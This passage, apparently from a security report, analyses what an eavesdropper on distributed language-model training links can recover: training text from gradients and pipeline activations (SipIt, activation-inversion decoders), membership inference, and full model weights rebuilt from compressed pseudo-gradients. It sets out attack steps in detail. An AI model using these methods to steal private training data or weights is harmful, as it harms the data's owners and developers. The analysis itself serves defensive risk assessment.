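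In a ring of more than two workers, each worker adds its values to a running sum and passes it on. An eavesdropper who taps the links on both sides of a worker can isolate that worker's values by subtracting the incoming sum from the outgoing one. With a tap on only one link, the eavesdropper gets just a fraction of one worker's gradient unmixed with other workers' values.

The links inside a data center are a better target for recovering text than the long-distance links between sites. A worker may contain thousands of chips, and the gradient that one chip computes may cover a single sequence of a few thousand tokens, which is within the range where the algebraic attacks work. The internal network averages the chips' gradients before the site sends the combined gradient over a long-distance link.

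### Why local steps make recovery harder

An attacker could try to convert a DiLoCo pseudo-gradient back into an ordinary gradient. In the one-weight example, the worker with the input 1 took two steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and sent −0.38. Dividing that by the learning rate and the number of steps gives an average gradient of −1.9, while the gradient at the starting weight was −2. An attacker who treated −1.9 as the starting gradient and knew the input would calculate the correct output as 2.9 instead of 3.

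The error is small because both steps used the same example and the weight barely moved. In a real run, each step uses a new batch, and later gradients depend on weights that the attacker doesn't know. In their 2023 conference paper *More than Enough is Too Much*, Wang, Hugh and Li point out that momentum, weight decay and learning rate changes make this kind of division even less accurate.

Alternatively, the attacker can imitate the worker by guessing the data, running the same local steps on it, comparing the result with the intercepted update and adjusting the guess. Wang, Hugh and Li consider this the most feasible way to recover data from multi-step updates. The attacker needs to know the number of examples, the batch size and the optimizer's settings. With DiLoCo, the attacker would also need AdamW's running averages at the start of the round, which depend on earlier batches and normally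 stay at the site.

Wang, Hugh and Li adjusted their guesses 3,000 times in each attack. Against DiLoCo, each adjustment would require repeating one worker's 500 steps and then working out how every guessed token affected the result. In the main experiment by Douillard and colleagues, each of the eight workers trained for 128 rounds. Attacking one round of one worker's training with 3,000 adjustments would therefore take more than 23 times the computation that worker used in the entire run.

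The table shows how quickly the amount of text that contributes to one update grows. The last four rows assume a batch of 4 million tokens divided equally among eight workers, with 500 local steps for the pseudo-gradients.

| Update | Tokens | Multiple of a width of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest test by Kalikman and colleagues | 256 | 0.03 |
| 128 texts of the maximum length in *SOMP* | 65,536 | 8 |
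| One worker's gradient | 500,000 | 61 |
| Average gradient of all workers | 4 million | 488 |
| One worker's pseudo-gradient | 250 million | 30,500 |
| Average pseudo-gradient of all workers | 2 billion | 244,000 |

Two billion tokens at 17 bits each take up about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ bits, so the 12-billion-value pseudo-gradient is only about six times as large as the text, down from 2,800 times.

For a small model, the pseudo-gradient can contain fewer bits than the text used to compute it. In the main DiLoCo experiment, each worker trained a model with 150 million weights on about 262 million tokens per round. As a list of tokens, that text takes up 4.5 × 10⁹ bits, almost twice as many as the pseudo-gradient contains at 16 bits per value. An attacker therefore could not recover every token without relying on the predictability of text to fill in the missing information.

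### Attacks on multi-step updates

In federated learning tests, local steps alone did not always prevent data recovery. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) simulates local training and reconstructs a separate version of the images for each pass (epoch) through the client's data, then matches the images across versions and averages them. In one experiment, a client made ten passes over 50 images. Reconstructions from later passes were worse, apparently because the attacker had estimated the image labels imperfectly. Quality did not decline this way when the attacker knew how many images had each label. Averaging the ten versions gave clearer images than any single pass.

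Li and Li also tried SOMP on multi-step updates, using GPT-2 and short movie reviews. It scored 99.1 on ROUGE-1 after two passes and still 95.7 after 20. Lower learning rates and larger mini-batches, which mean fewer steps per pass, helped the attacker.

The client used the same reviews in every pass, which helps explain these scores. Running 20 passes added steps but no new text. At a low learning rate, the weights hardly changed, so the update was close to a multiple of a single gradient computed on all the reviews. DiLoCo workers, however, use new text at nearly every step. Li and Li don't say how many reviews each update covered, so it is hard to judge how far the result would extend.

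Wang, Hugh and Li were more skeptical after testing attacks under conditions closer to commercial federated learning. They found that earlier attack code gave the model unusually large random weights, between −0.5 and 0.5, which made its gradients more revealing. On single CIFAR-10 images, the search attack by Zhu and colleagues worked best with those weights and certain random starting guesses. With PyTorch's default starting weights, the recovered images were much noisier, and with a trained model they were barely recognizable.

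Wang, Hugh and Li also used the large random weights to compare one step on one image of a handwritten character with two steps on two such images, one per step. Structural similarity between the original and recovered images, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 1.00 to 0.70 for the better of two attacks. They attribute the drop to the second step, but the number of images also doubled, so the test does not separate the two causes. In another test, with 16 CIFAR-10 images in a single step, the attack recovered only one recognizable image.

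Wang, Hugh and Li also found, in the 2024 journal version, that earlier attack code had computed the target gradients with the model in evaluation mode, which changes how some layers process a batch. When they switched the model to training mode, as in a real run, the attack recovered almost nothing from untrained ResNet image classifiers. It recovered a little from trained ones, such as a red round object or a four-legged animal. Recovering even a single image from a vision transformer was hard.

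The protection in the ResNets came mainly from batch normalization, which adjusts each image's values according to the other images in the batch. Language models generally normalize each token separately, so they don't get this protection. The tests also used search attacks on images, which are often less accurate than the algebraic attacks on text. The tests are good evidence that laboratory settings had exaggerated the threat to image data, but they can't show that multi-step updates protect text.

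A literature search found no attack on DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients, though one may exist. The federated learning experiments use small datasets, often with repeated passes over the same examples. None comes close to recovering hundreds of millions of different tokens from a single update produced with AdamW. Known methods therefore seem unlikely to recover all the training text from a large DiLoCo run, mainly because each round contains so much new text. Short rounds on small private datasets would be much more vulnerable.

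### Checking whether a particular text was in the batch

An eavesdropper who can't reconstruct a batch may still be able to check whether it contained a text they already have, which is called membership inference. If they have the model's weights from that training step, they can compute the text's gradient and measure its cosine similarity with the intercepted average gradient.

Suppose a batch contains 488 sequences of 8,192 tokens, and their gradients are equally large and point in unrelated directions. The average gradient would then have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{488}$, or 0.045, with the gradient of each sequence in the batch. For a sequence outside the batch, the similarity would typically be about ±0.00001, because random directions in 12 billion dimensions are almost perpendicular. Checking whether a particular sequence was in the batch can therefore work even when the batch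 is far too large to reconstruct.

Real gradients are related to each other. Two news articles push many of the same weights in the same direction, so an article that was not in the batch could also match well. The eavesdropper would need to compare the suspected text with similar texts that they know were not in the batch. They may also have only part of a sequence. A 500-token document makes up one part in 8,000 of the batch, which lowers the estimated similarity to about 0.011.

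For a pseudo-gradient that covers 2 billion tokens, the same calculation gives 0.0005, without counting how AdamW and the changing weights distort the match. Similarities between ordinary texts could easily hide a signal that weak. These figures come from the geometry of random directions, not from an experiment on intercepted training traffic.

The eavesdropper can also run the test on weights rebuilt from the updates. Training usually makes a model better at predicting text it has seen, so they can compare how well the model predicts a document before and after a round. An unusually large improvement suggests that the document, or something very similar, was in the data. The effect is likely to be small in pre-training if the model sees each document only once, and larger in fine-tuning with repeated passes over a small dataset.

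### Finding similar data from the change in weights

Averaging preserves the overall direction in which the data moved the model. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) use the difference between a model's original and fine-tuned weights to look for data similar to the training data. They search a large public collection for the texts whose gradients best match that difference. This can work even when the collection contains none of the training texts.

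In two cases, the texts selected by Morris and colleagues' method closed most of the gap between random data and an expert benchmark. For a model trained to classify news articles, another model trained on the selected texts reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for randomly selected texts and 88 percent for the benchmark. For a model trained on web documents, the selected texts reduced perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for an expert model.

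An eavesdropper with the starting weights and every pseudo-gradient has the same information as someone with the model from before and after training. They could learn, for example, that a company had fine-tuned its model on medical questions or legal contracts, and find public data that trains similar skills. The method does not recover the private texts. The main results are for fine-tuning, where the data has a narrow purpose, so they are weaker evidence about pre-training on a broad mixture of web pages.

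### Text that the model has memorized

Once an eavesdropper has rebuilt the weights, they can also look for training text that the model has memorized. They give the model the beginning of a document that was probably in the training data and check whether it continues with the original wording. This is most likely to work for text that appears many times in the training data. The number of workers and the batch size don't hinder the search itself, because the eavesdropper queries the trained model rather than trying to separate a gradient into the contributions of individual examples.

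Anyone else with the weights could do the same, but an eavesdropper who has rebuilt every round also has versions the developer never released. They can see when the model first reproduces a passage and narrow down when it was trained on that passage. If the developer later trains the model not to repeat private text, the eavesdropper can use a version from before that training.

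## Activations and backward signals in pipeline-parallel training

Weight gradients and pseudo-gradients are hard to turn back into text because they sum the contributions of many tokens. In pipeline-parallel training, each site holds different layers, and the weights and their gradients stay at the sites. The links between sites carry activations forward and activation gradients back, with a separate row of numbers for each token in both directions.

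A large batch doesn't hide the text, because each token has its own row of activations. In a model with a width of 8,192, a row takes up about 131,000 bits at 16 bits per number, while 17 bits are enough to identify the token. A batch of 4 million tokens produces 4 million separate rows, so an eavesdropper can work on any one sequence without first separating it from the others.

### How far developers use pipelines between sites

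Operators usually keep pipelines inside a data center because the stages exchange so much data. At that width, a batch of 4 million tokens produces 66 gigabytes of activations, and every step sends that much data across each boundary in each direction. Each transfer takes 105 seconds over a 5 Gbps link. By comparison, a DiLoCo worker training a 12-billion-parameter model sends 24 gigabytes at 16 bits, and only once in hundreds of steps.

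Pipelines over slow links depend on heavy compression. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia. They divided its 32 layers into 32 stages and put no two consecutive stages in the same region. The connections ran at 60 to 350 megabits per second. Compression made the run as fast as one inside a single region. Without it, training was 13 times slower.

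*Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi et al., 2026) combines the two kinds of traffic. Some participants hold a complete model, while groups of smaller participants form a pipeline over the internet. All of them exchange compressed pseudo-gradients every 50 steps. The researchers simulated the slow links and trained models of up to 1 billion parameters.

A literature search found only one cross-region pipeline on real links, the 8-billion-parameter run. Pipeline training across sites is therefore a research practice so far, and there is no evidence that a large developer trains its main models this way.

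### Why an activation identifies its text

A decoder's activations almost always still contain the text, even though its layers mix tokens together and rescale the results. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different texts almost never produce the same activations. This holds even for the last token's activation alone, across all possible texts up to the model's maximum length.

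The proof treats the activations as functions of the weights. In a toy model with one weight w, one text might produce the activation w² and another the activation w. These are equal only when w² − w = 0, that is, when w is 0 or 1. A starting weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of making them equal.

A real model's activations are also real-analytic functions of its weights, a type of smooth function. The squared distance between two texts' activations is therefore either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. To rule out the first case, the researchers need only one choice of weights that gives the two texts different activations. If the texts differ in the last token, the researchers choose weights that pass its embedding straight through. Otherwise, they set one attention head to copy the token from the first position where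 the texts differ.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that the result still holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps. Each step stretches and bends the space of possible weights but almost never flattens a region with volume into one without, so training almost certainly does not move the weights onto the thin set. The theorem covers gradient descent, but developers normally train language models with AdamW.

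It also assumes exact numbers, but computers round, so the distance between activations matters to an attacker. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, on six models and found no two with the same activation, counting activations less than 0.000001 apart as identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 after the middle layer and 0.620 after the last.

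### Recovering text token by token

SipIt, the attack in the same paper, recovers the text from left to right, one token at a time, as DAGER does. It needs the activation at every position, which pipeline traffic supplies, and the weights of every layer before the tapped boundary.

In a toy model with a three-word vocabulary, "cat" is represented by 1, "sat" by 2 and "dog" by 4. Each activation is the word's own number plus half the number of the word before it. An eavesdropper intercepts 1 and 2.5. Only "cat" gives 1 in the first position. After "cat", the three words would give 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5, so the second word is "sat". The closest candidates are 1 apart, so the attack would still work if every intercepted number were wrong by less than 0.5. Nikolaou and colleagues prove the same rule for SipIt on real models. It succeeds as long as the error in each activation is less than half the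 distance between the two closest candidates.

SipIt uses gradients to choose which tokens to test first, because trying the whole vocabulary at each position would be slow. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in an average of 28 seconds each. Testing tokens in random order took more than an hour per prompt. SipIt also recovered all the 10-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. The researchers did not round the activations in that test, though an operator might round them before sending them.

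The Llama prompts took about 55 seconds per token to recover. At that speed, recovering one batch of 4 million tokens would take seven years on a single GPU. But the sequences are independent, so an eavesdropper could recover only a few sequences or divide the work among many GPUs.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower version of the attack on GPT-2 Small. Their program adjusts an artificial embedding until it produces the intercepted activation, then looks for the real token nearest to that embedding. With 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, it recovered 66.9 percent of 10-token web passages exactly. With 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5 percent. Doubling the adjustments without adding candidates had already raised recovery to about 84 percent, so the wider choice of candidates, to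 which the researchers attribute the improvement, explains only part of it. In a direct comparison, SipIt recovered every passage and took 0.65 seconds per token, while the slower attack took about 31.

Most of the tokens the attack missed were common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, whose embeddings lie close together. Names, numbers and technical terms were much easier to recover. The attacker can check a recovery by running the recovered tokens through the model and comparing the resulting activations with the intercepted ones. By the end of a passage, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong recoveries than for correct ones. Rounding the traffic would narrow that gap, because even the correct text would no longer match exactly. Gradient attacks such as GRAB have no comparably reliable check.

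An eavesdropper seldom has the exact weights, because they stay at the sites. As with DAGER, one exception is when a company fine-tunes a public model with its early layers frozen. If the frozen layers include all of the first site's layers, an eavesdropper on that site's outgoing link could use SipIt throughout the run.

### The Activation Inversion Attack

If fine-tuning also changes the early layers, the public model may still be close enough. Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, tested this with an attacker who takes part in the training. They fine-tuned GPT2-XL, Bloom-7B1 and LLaMA3-8B in six stages. The attacker ran the third stage and followed the protocol, but kept the activations that arrived from the second. The attack has three steps:

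1. The attacker downloads the original public model and runs text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through its early layers. This gives pairs of texts and activations.
2. The attacker trains a 12-layer decoder on these pairs to predict the text from the activations.
3. The attacker feeds the activations from the private run into this decoder.

The decoder was never trained on activations from the fine-tuned model, but it still works because fine-tuning barely changes the early layers' output. For the same text, the cosine similarity between the activations before and after fine-tuning was almost 1 in the early layers and above 0.5 in the later ones. Dai and colleagues made the test harder for the attacker by training for five passes over the private data, to move the fine-tuned model as far as possible from the public one.

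The four private datasets were web pages, scientific papers, a broad text collection and invented personal records. The table gives the range of ROUGE-1 scores (out of 100) across all four, and the share of email addresses and phone numbers in the personal records that the attacker recovered without error.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | Emails | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 84–98 | 55% | 25% |
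| Bloom-7B1 | 80–97 | 62% | 42% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 80–96 | 42% | 16% |

The paper's introduction gives the 62 percent figure for GPT2-XL, but its results give it for Bloom-7B1. For comparison, the researchers also prompted the fine-tuned models to repeat the records from memory. This produced at most 18 percent of the email addresses and 1 percent of the phone numbers, far less than the activations revealed.

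Predictable details were easiest to recover. The attacker got at least 95 percent of birthdays right but only 4 to 17 percent of UUIDs, which are long random identifiers, although it usually recovered more than 80 percent of the characters in a long string. A decoder trained on Wikipedia relies partly on which text is likely to come next, and this helps with ordinary sentences but not with random characters. SipIt-style attacks with the exact weights have the opposite weakness and mostly miss common words.

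The attack became less accurate when the attacker held a later stage, where fine-tuning changes the activations more. It also depended on the decoder having the same architecture as the private model. The recovered text had a perplexity below 17 when the architectures matched. When they differed, the perplexity was at least 24 and in some tests more than 7,000, which means the attack had failed.

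Dai and colleagues' attacker knows the third stage's weights and infers the model's architecture from them. An outside eavesdropper has neither, but the attack uses only the incoming activations, which an unencrypted link would reveal, and the public model, which anyone can download. The eavesdropper would still have to find out which public model the run started from and which layer's output the link carries. The length of each token's activation vector gives the model's width, which rules out most candidates. The eavesdropper could train a decoder for each remaining candidate and see which one produces readable text. This search adds work for an outsider but doesn't make the attack fundamentally harder.

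### Pre-training from random weights

When a training run starts from random weights, no public model produces similar activations. The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues still applies, so the activations identify the text, but the eavesdropper has nothing to decode them with, because a decoder trained on another model's activations would not work on them.

Activations still carry some information about the input tokens. Each transformer layer adds its result to its input, so, as Ramasinghe and colleagues point out, every layer's output contains the token's original embedding as one term of a sum. Every "the" in a batch shares that term. An eavesdropper on an early boundary could try to group similar rows of activations and match the largest groups to the most common words, as codebreakers do with simple substitution ciphers. The context that the layers add would blur the groups, especially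 at later boundaries. The embeddings also change during training, though only slightly from one step to the next. No one is known to have tried this attack on training traffic.

Recorded activations may also become readable later if the developer publishes the finished model. Its weights are almost the same as those that produced the activations in the last steps of the run, so an eavesdropper who kept those activations could try SipIt, or train a decoder on the published model as Dai and colleagues did. A published checkpoint from the middle of the run would allow the same attacks on activations from the steps around it.

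### Activation gradients and labels

The backward traffic depends on the correct answers. In a model that answers yes or no, the slope of the usual error measure at the output is the predicted probability of "yes" minus the correct answer, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the model predicts 0.1, the slope is 0.1 when the answer is no and −0.9 when it is yes. If a later stage multiplies the activation by a weight of 2, the activation gradients are 0.2 and −1.8. An eavesdropper can sort the examples into two groups by sign without knowing the weight. In a large model, the gradient would be a long row of numbers whose direction depends on the correct answer, and the two groups would be harder to separate.

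This matters most when the labels are more sensitive than the inputs, such as diagnoses attached to medical notes. In ordinary language-model training, the label at each position is the next token, so anyone who can read the text from the forward traffic already has the labels.

Backward signals can also undo a protection applied to the forward traffic. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, examined a system in which a trusted machine sends disguised activations to a cloud server, mixing the real rows with decoys so that the server can't tell which are real. The server returns its output, and the trusted machine calculates the error and sends back the gradient. The error doesn't depend on the decoys, so their gradients are exactly zero and the server can pick out the real rows. An eavesdropper who records traffic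 in both directions could do the same.

On both datasets in the study, runs that had passed a privacy check on the forward traffic failed it once the check included the gradient. An attack on the contents of the messages recovered only 0.65 to 1.50 percentage points more of the tokens than making the same guess every time. Politis and Pappas did not measure five classes of attack, including those that combine observations from many steps. Their result shows that the decoys failed, but not that an attacker could read much of the text they were meant to hide. A literature search found no other measurements of what activation gradients reveal in language-model training.

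### Compression that sends the text along

Compression may not help the operator, even though it leaves fewer numbers to intercept. Ramasinghe and colleagues report a hundredfold reduction with activations that the next site can rebuild exactly, but their method needs the tokens themselves at every stage.

Normal compression works badly in a pipeline because each site computes with the rounded output of the one before, so the errors accumulate from stage to stage. Ramasinghe and colleagues instead restrict what the layers can add. In their networks, all the layers' additions to a token's row lie in the same small subspace, which has 40 dimensions in a model with a width of 4,096. The sending site subtracts the known embeddings and transmits the 40 coordinates of what is left. The receiving site reverses the process. If X is the full activation, U the matrix that describes the subspace, P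 the position embeddings and t the list of tokens, then

$$Z = \big(X - P - T_{\text{fixed}}[t]\big)\,U, \qquad X = Z\,U^{\top} + P + T_{\text{fixed}}[t]$$

Only Z counts as the compressed activation. $T_{\text{fixed}}$ is a frozen embedding table, and every site receives a copy at the start.

In a small example, the embedding of "cat" is (1, 0, 2), and the layers can add only multiples of (0.6, 0.8, 0). If they add five times that direction, the activation is (4, 4, 2). The sender subtracts the embedding and transmits the single number 5. The receiver multiplies the direction by 5 and gets (3, 4, 0). To recover the activation, it must then add the embedding of "cat", so it needs the word's identity as well as the number 5.

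Every receiving stage needs the token list t, but the equations don't specify how it gets there. Each site might load the same text from its own copy of the dataset, so the list would not need to cross the link during training. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky, 2026) states that in its version of the method, the sender transmits the compressed activation and the token identities together on the same channel.

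If an operator used that version over an unencrypted link, an eavesdropper could read the training text without an attack or the model's weights. They would need only the tokenizer, the table that matches each number to a piece of text, and many developers use public tokenizers. The token list adds about 17 bits per token to the 640 needed for 40 coordinates at 16 bits each, so an operator considering only bandwidth has little reason to leave it out.

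Someone with the weights could probably identify the text from the coordinates, even without the token list. The coordinates also include a trainable part of each token's embedding, and the 640 bits in each token's 40 coordinates are far more than the 17 needed to specify a token. An attacker could compress the activation for each candidate token and compare the result with the intercepted coordinates, as in SipIt. However, the distances between candidates might be much smaller in 40 dimensions than in 4,096, and no known experiment has measured them.

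Researchers disagree about how well the hundredfold compression preserves the model. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a 640-million-parameter model for the same number of steps with and without compression, and perplexity was slightly better with it (12.53 against 12.61). Janson and colleagues compared models trained on the same number of tokens and found a substantial loss of accuracy. They also say the activations don't strictly stay inside the subspace. When Obeidi and colleagues tested a 512-million-parameter model, perplexity rose from 15.4 to 17.1 with only eightfold compression, though their use of 50 local steps between exchanges may have contributed to the increase. With milder compression, each message contains more information about the activation, but this makes little difference to how much text an interceptor can recover if the token list crosses the same link.

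### Following both sites from known starting weights

Keeping the weights at the sites doesn't necessarily keep them secret. In the earlier two-site example, the early site had a weight of 1.5 and the later site a weight of 2. The activation 3 crossed the link in one direction and the activation gradient −4 in the other. An eavesdropper who knows both starting weights can work out everything else:

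- The input was 3 / 1.5 = 2.
- The gradient for the early weight was −4 × 2 = −8.
- The slope at the output was −4 / 2 = −2, so the gradient for the later weight was −2 × 3 = −6.

At a learning rate of 0.01, the weights become 1.58 and 2.06. The eavesdropper now has the weights for the next step and can repeat the calculation.

The same reasoning works for a language model. At the first step of a fine-tuning run, the weights exactly match the public model's, so SipIt could recover the text without the approximation that Dai and colleagues needed. The eavesdropper can then compute the early site's weight gradients from the text and the intercepted activation gradients, and the later site's weight gradients from the intercepted activations and the next tokens. They then apply the optimizer and move on to the second batch, so tapping one link between two sites would be enough to follow the complete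 model.

This takes much more computation than adding up pseudo-gradients, because the eavesdropper has to repeat the training computation, and also recover the text if the token list doesn't cross the link. That might be practical for a short fine-tuning run, but for a large pre-training run it would take at least as much computation as training a model from scratch. A missed batch, dropout or small differences in rounding would make the copy drift from the original, though the eavesdropper could detect this by comparing its activations with the intercepted ones. The method follows from how pipelines compute gradients, but a literature search found no test of it.

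### Training a copy of a stage

An eavesdropper who doesn't know the starting weights could try to imitate each site instead. Taps on both sides of a middle site record what goes in and what comes out for every token. If the site held a single weight, and 3 went in and 6 came out, the weight must be 2. For a linear layer with a width of 8,192, the eavesdropper would need 8,192 tokens with linearly independent inputs, about 0.2 percent of a batch of 4 million tokens.

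A real stage also contains attention and nonlinear functions, so no simple formula gives its weights. The eavesdropper would have to train a model of the same shape until it turned the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs. The backward traffic provides a second target, because a good copy should also turn the incoming activation gradients into the outgoing ones. The copy would work in place of the original stage even though its weights might differ, since swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, reorders the weights without changing the output.

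The first and last sites need different treatment because each has a link on only one side. The first site's input is the text, which the eavesdropper has to recover or read from the token list. The last site's output never leaves the site, but the eavesdropper knows it should predict the next token. A single tapped link in a two-site pipeline that sends token identities would therefore provide training data for copies of both halves of the model, even if the run began from random weights.

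The stages also change during training, so recordings from different steps describe slightly different functions. The best recordings would come from the end of the run, when learning rates are usually low and the weights barely change. It is unknown how many tokens the eavesdropper would need. Each step provides millions of exact input and output rows, which are much more detailed than the text answers developers commonly use to train imitations of a finished model, but a stage may contain billions of weights.

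A literature search found no experiment that trained a copy of a language-model stage from recorded traffic. The closest work, *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), concerns participants in the training rather than eavesdroppers. It repeatedly transforms the stages so that pieces collected at different times don't fit together. It is still unknown whether someone could copy a stage from its inputs and outputs, so an operator can't assume the model is safe just because the traffic doesn't contain its weights.

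## Whether compressing the updates limits the leak

Developers who train across sites save bandwidth by compressing their updates into fewer or coarser numbers. This mostly doesn't limit what an eavesdropper learns about the model's weights, because the receiving workers get only the compressed update too. Compression did defeat early attacks on the training data, but not later ones that took it into account.

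### Four techniques on one update

Suppose a worker's pseudo-gradient for four weights is 0.61, −0.17, 0.28 and −0.16.

Quantization writes each number in fewer bits. Rounding to the nearest power of two, as Streaming DiLoCo's 4-bit format does, turns the update into 0.5, −0.125, 0.25 and −0.125. Sign compression, the crudest version, keeps only one bit per number for its sign, so the update becomes plus, minus, plus, minus.

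Top-k sparsification, also called pruning, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and drops the rest. With k = 2, the worker sends 0.61 for position 1 and 0.28 for position 3, and the receivers treat the other two entries as zero. The positions also use bandwidth. In a model with 12 billion weights, a position written out in full takes 34 bits.

Low-rank compression arranges the numbers as a matrix and approximates it by a column multiplied by a row:

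$$\begin{pmatrix}0.61&-0.17\\0.28&-0.16\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.3&-0.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.2\\0.3&-0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The worker sends only the column and the row. This saves nothing for a matrix of four numbers, but for a square matrix with a width of 8,192, the worker sends 16,384 numbers instead of 67 million. Adding column-row pairs improves the approximation, and the number of pairs is the approximation's rank.

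Error feedback works alongside any of these, and it makes small movements reach the other workers later instead of being lost. After the top-2 message, the worker stores the part it left out, which is 0, −0.17, 0 and −0.16. If its next pseudo-gradient is 0.10, −0.20, 0.05 and −0.02, it adds the stored part and gets 0.10, −0.37, 0.05 and −0.18. The entries in positions 2 and 4 are now the largest in magnitude, so the worker sends those and stores 0.10 and 0.05 for later.

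### Why the eavesdropper's copy stays exact

Let C be the compression rule, $\Delta_m$ worker m's pseudo-gradient and $e_m$ its stored remainder. In each round the worker sends $q_m$ and updates the remainder:

$$q_m = C(\Delta_m + e_m), \qquad e_m \leftarrow \Delta_m + e_m - q_m$$

The outer optimizer then updates the shared weights using the average of the $q_m$. No other worker sees $\Delta_m$ or $e_m$, so the shared weights depend on them only through $q_m$. An eavesdropper who intercepts every $q_m$ and knows the starting weights and outer optimizer can repeat the calculation and get the same shared weights, including any changes caused by compression.

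If all four weights start at 1 and the outer step simply subtracts the update, the top-2 message changes them to 0.39, 1, 0.72 and 1, both at the sites and in the eavesdropper's copy. The worker's own training had produced 0.39, 1.17, 0.72 and 1.16, but the worker replaces those values with the shared ones.

The copies of the model at different sites stay identical only if each worker applies the compressed version of its own update too. If workers applied their exact updates instead, the copies would drift apart, and an eavesdropper's copy would differ from each of them. The largest practical demonstration is the Covenant-72B run, in which every participant rebuilt the same 72-billion-parameter model from heavily compressed uploads.

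AdamW's running averages, the results of any local training a worker has not yet sent, and the stored remainder stay at the sites. The remainder is not part of the shared model unless the worker sends it before the run ends. Without this data, an eavesdropper couldn't continue a worker's training exactly where it stopped, but could run the shared model or train it further with a fresh optimizer.

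### Streaming DiLoCo, SparseLoCo and PULSELoCo

Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard et al.) rounds each worker's pseudo-gradient before combining it with the others, so the messages contain individual workers' updates, which are more useful than a sum for recovering data. Each worker keeps a global copy of the weights for the outer optimizer, separate from the copy it trains. An eavesdropper can follow the global copy, fragment by fragment, but the training copy may also include local progress that hasn't been sent. The eavesdropper's model can therefore lag behind the training copy by up to about one round of one worker's training.

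More aggressive compression needs a different training method. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that adding top-k to DiLoCo makes the model substantially worse when workers drop most of the entries, and that adding error feedback doesn't solve the problem. The paper's method, SparseLoCo, builds error feedback into its update rule and also rounds the surviving values to 2 bits, with no observed loss. It reached a lower error than DiLoCo at intervals of 15, 30, 50 and 100 local steps. An eavesdropper would do the same calculation as before, using sparser messages.

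PULSELoCo, the companion to PULSESync's weight patches, uses a different test to choose what to send. A worker adds its stored remainder to its pseudo-gradient and sends only the entries large enough to change the weight's 16-bit BF16 value. For a weight of 0.6016, the threshold is about 0.002. If local training moves the weight by 0.0008 each round, the worker sends nothing for two rounds and then sends 0.0024 in the third.

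Miahi and Belilovsky tested this by training four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, on math problems using reinforcement learning. Each run used four workers, which took four or eight local steps per round. Each worker sent only 3.6 to 5.2 percent of its values, at full 32-bit precision. For the largest model, this reduced a message from DiLoCo's 30.5 gigabytes to 1.77. The models sometimes improved more slowly at first, but their final scores were within the normal variation between DiLoCo runs.

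PULSELoCo hides very little of the model. A worker withholds an entry only when applying it at that moment would not change the BF16 weight, so the missing part is roughly what BF16 rounding would discard. Top-k can withhold larger entries.

The choice of entries also reveals something about the weights. A weight near 0.6 usually has to move by about 0.002 before the worker sends an update for it, but a weight near 0.006 has to move by only about 0.000015. If tiny values keep arriving for one position, the weight there is probably small. An eavesdropper who lacks the starting weights could use this to estimate the sizes of many weights, though rough sizes without signs would not produce a working model. This follows from the selection rule, and no known experiment has tested it.

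Compression also reduces the amount of data an eavesdropper has to store and process. For a 12-billion-parameter model, 128 rounds of one worker's pseudo-gradients take up 6.1 terabytes at 32 bits per value and 0.77 terabytes at 4 bits. If the traffic is compressed enough to fit an ordinary internet connection, an eavesdropper can also copy it over one.

### Formats that need a seed or earlier messages

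Some formats are unreadable without information that the sites share in advance. In a seeded random projection, the sender and receivers use the same seed to generate the same random patterns. Suppose the pattern for the four-number update is plus, minus, minus, plus. The worker applies those signs and sends the sum:

$$0.61 + 0.17 - 0.28 - 0.16 = 0.34$$

The receivers divide 0.34 by four and put the signs back, which gives the estimate 0.085, −0.085, −0.085 and 0.085. A single projection gives a poor estimate, so a real system would send many. An eavesdropper without the seed has the number 0.34 but doesn't know which mixture of entries it represents.

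A shared random seed could also hide which weights the transmitted values belong to. Douillard and colleagues mention a constant stream of randomly chosen parameters as an extreme variant of their method. If the workers used a shared seed to choose the parameters, they could send the values without their positions, and an outsider without the seed would not know which weights to change.

However, an outsider may be able to guess an ordinary seed, as with the seed for the starting weights. A 32-bit seed has only about 4 billion possibilities. An eavesdropper with the starting weights could decode a message with each likely seed and check which result improves the model. An operator could prevent this by generating the patterns from a long secret key with a cryptographic generator. But the operator would then have to distribute and protect that key, and could use it to encrypt the whole link.

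Other formats depend on earlier messages. If workers send a new projection matrix only every hundred rounds, an eavesdropper who starts recording in between must wait for the next one to decode the updates. Anyone can unpack messages compressed with standard software, such as the program PULSELoCo uses, because unpacking them requires no secret.

### Pruning as a defense in 2019 and 2021

For training data, the exact-copy argument doesn't apply. The attacker wants to know what produced the update, and compression discards some of the evidence.

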